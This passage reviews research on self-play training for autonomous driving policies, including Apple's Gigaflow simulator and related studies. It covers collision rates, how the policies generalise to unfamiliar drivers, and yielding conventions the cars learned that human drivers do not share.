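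Driving is a closer test, because researchers have trained drivers with the same self-play methods and then put them among unfamiliar drivers. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share each map. One network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. Each road user has its own randomly chosen reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and so on. It sees only its own weights, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers that run red lights, and a few willing to drive against the traffic. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days and cost less than $8,000, or $5 per million kilometres.

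The finished policy beat the previous best results on three standard driving tests without further training, although it had never trained with the other vehicles' driving models or on human data. In one test, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because another vehicle swerved into it or because the scenario began with a collision in progress. This is their own assessment, but it is strong evidence that self-play can prepare an agent for some unfamiliar agents.

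The vehicles travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it looks of how they would handle new opponents, because every vehicle in that test ran the same policy, with settings that put safety first. The racing drones that had trained together also avoided each other almost perfectly.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured how much the collisions caused by self-play drivers depend on the other vehicles on the road. Drivers trained without randomised rewards caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves. They caused about ten times as many among vehicles that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Training for up to 100 billion steps didn't steadily reduce this gap. A designer who tested the drivers only among copies would have concluded that the problem was solved early in training.

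They credit Gigaflow's better results to its randomised rewards, which make the training partners more varied. That is plausible, but variety isn't sufficient. Sisask and colleagues also randomised the rewards, and their cars scored about 30 out of 100 on the same routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had far less training. They were also trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, while Gigaflow was trained on variants of the test maps. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

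Their better network hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it had more trouble determining which car should go first. When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars would brake in time and then wait, with neither giving way. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road yielded 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one of the 63. The cars had learned a convention for yielding to each other that human drivers don't share.

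*SPACeR* (2025) also warns that drivers trained through self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for driving as a model of human behaviour would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) add a small amount of human driving data to self-play in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

Gigaflow's policy also received other vehicles' positions and speeds directly, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it only in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the first limit by training policies to drive from images, and reports that their skills carry over to real-world observations after some adaptation. A policy that can recognise a car in a real image must still predict whether its driver will give way, and that prediction depends on the drivers the policy met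 in training.
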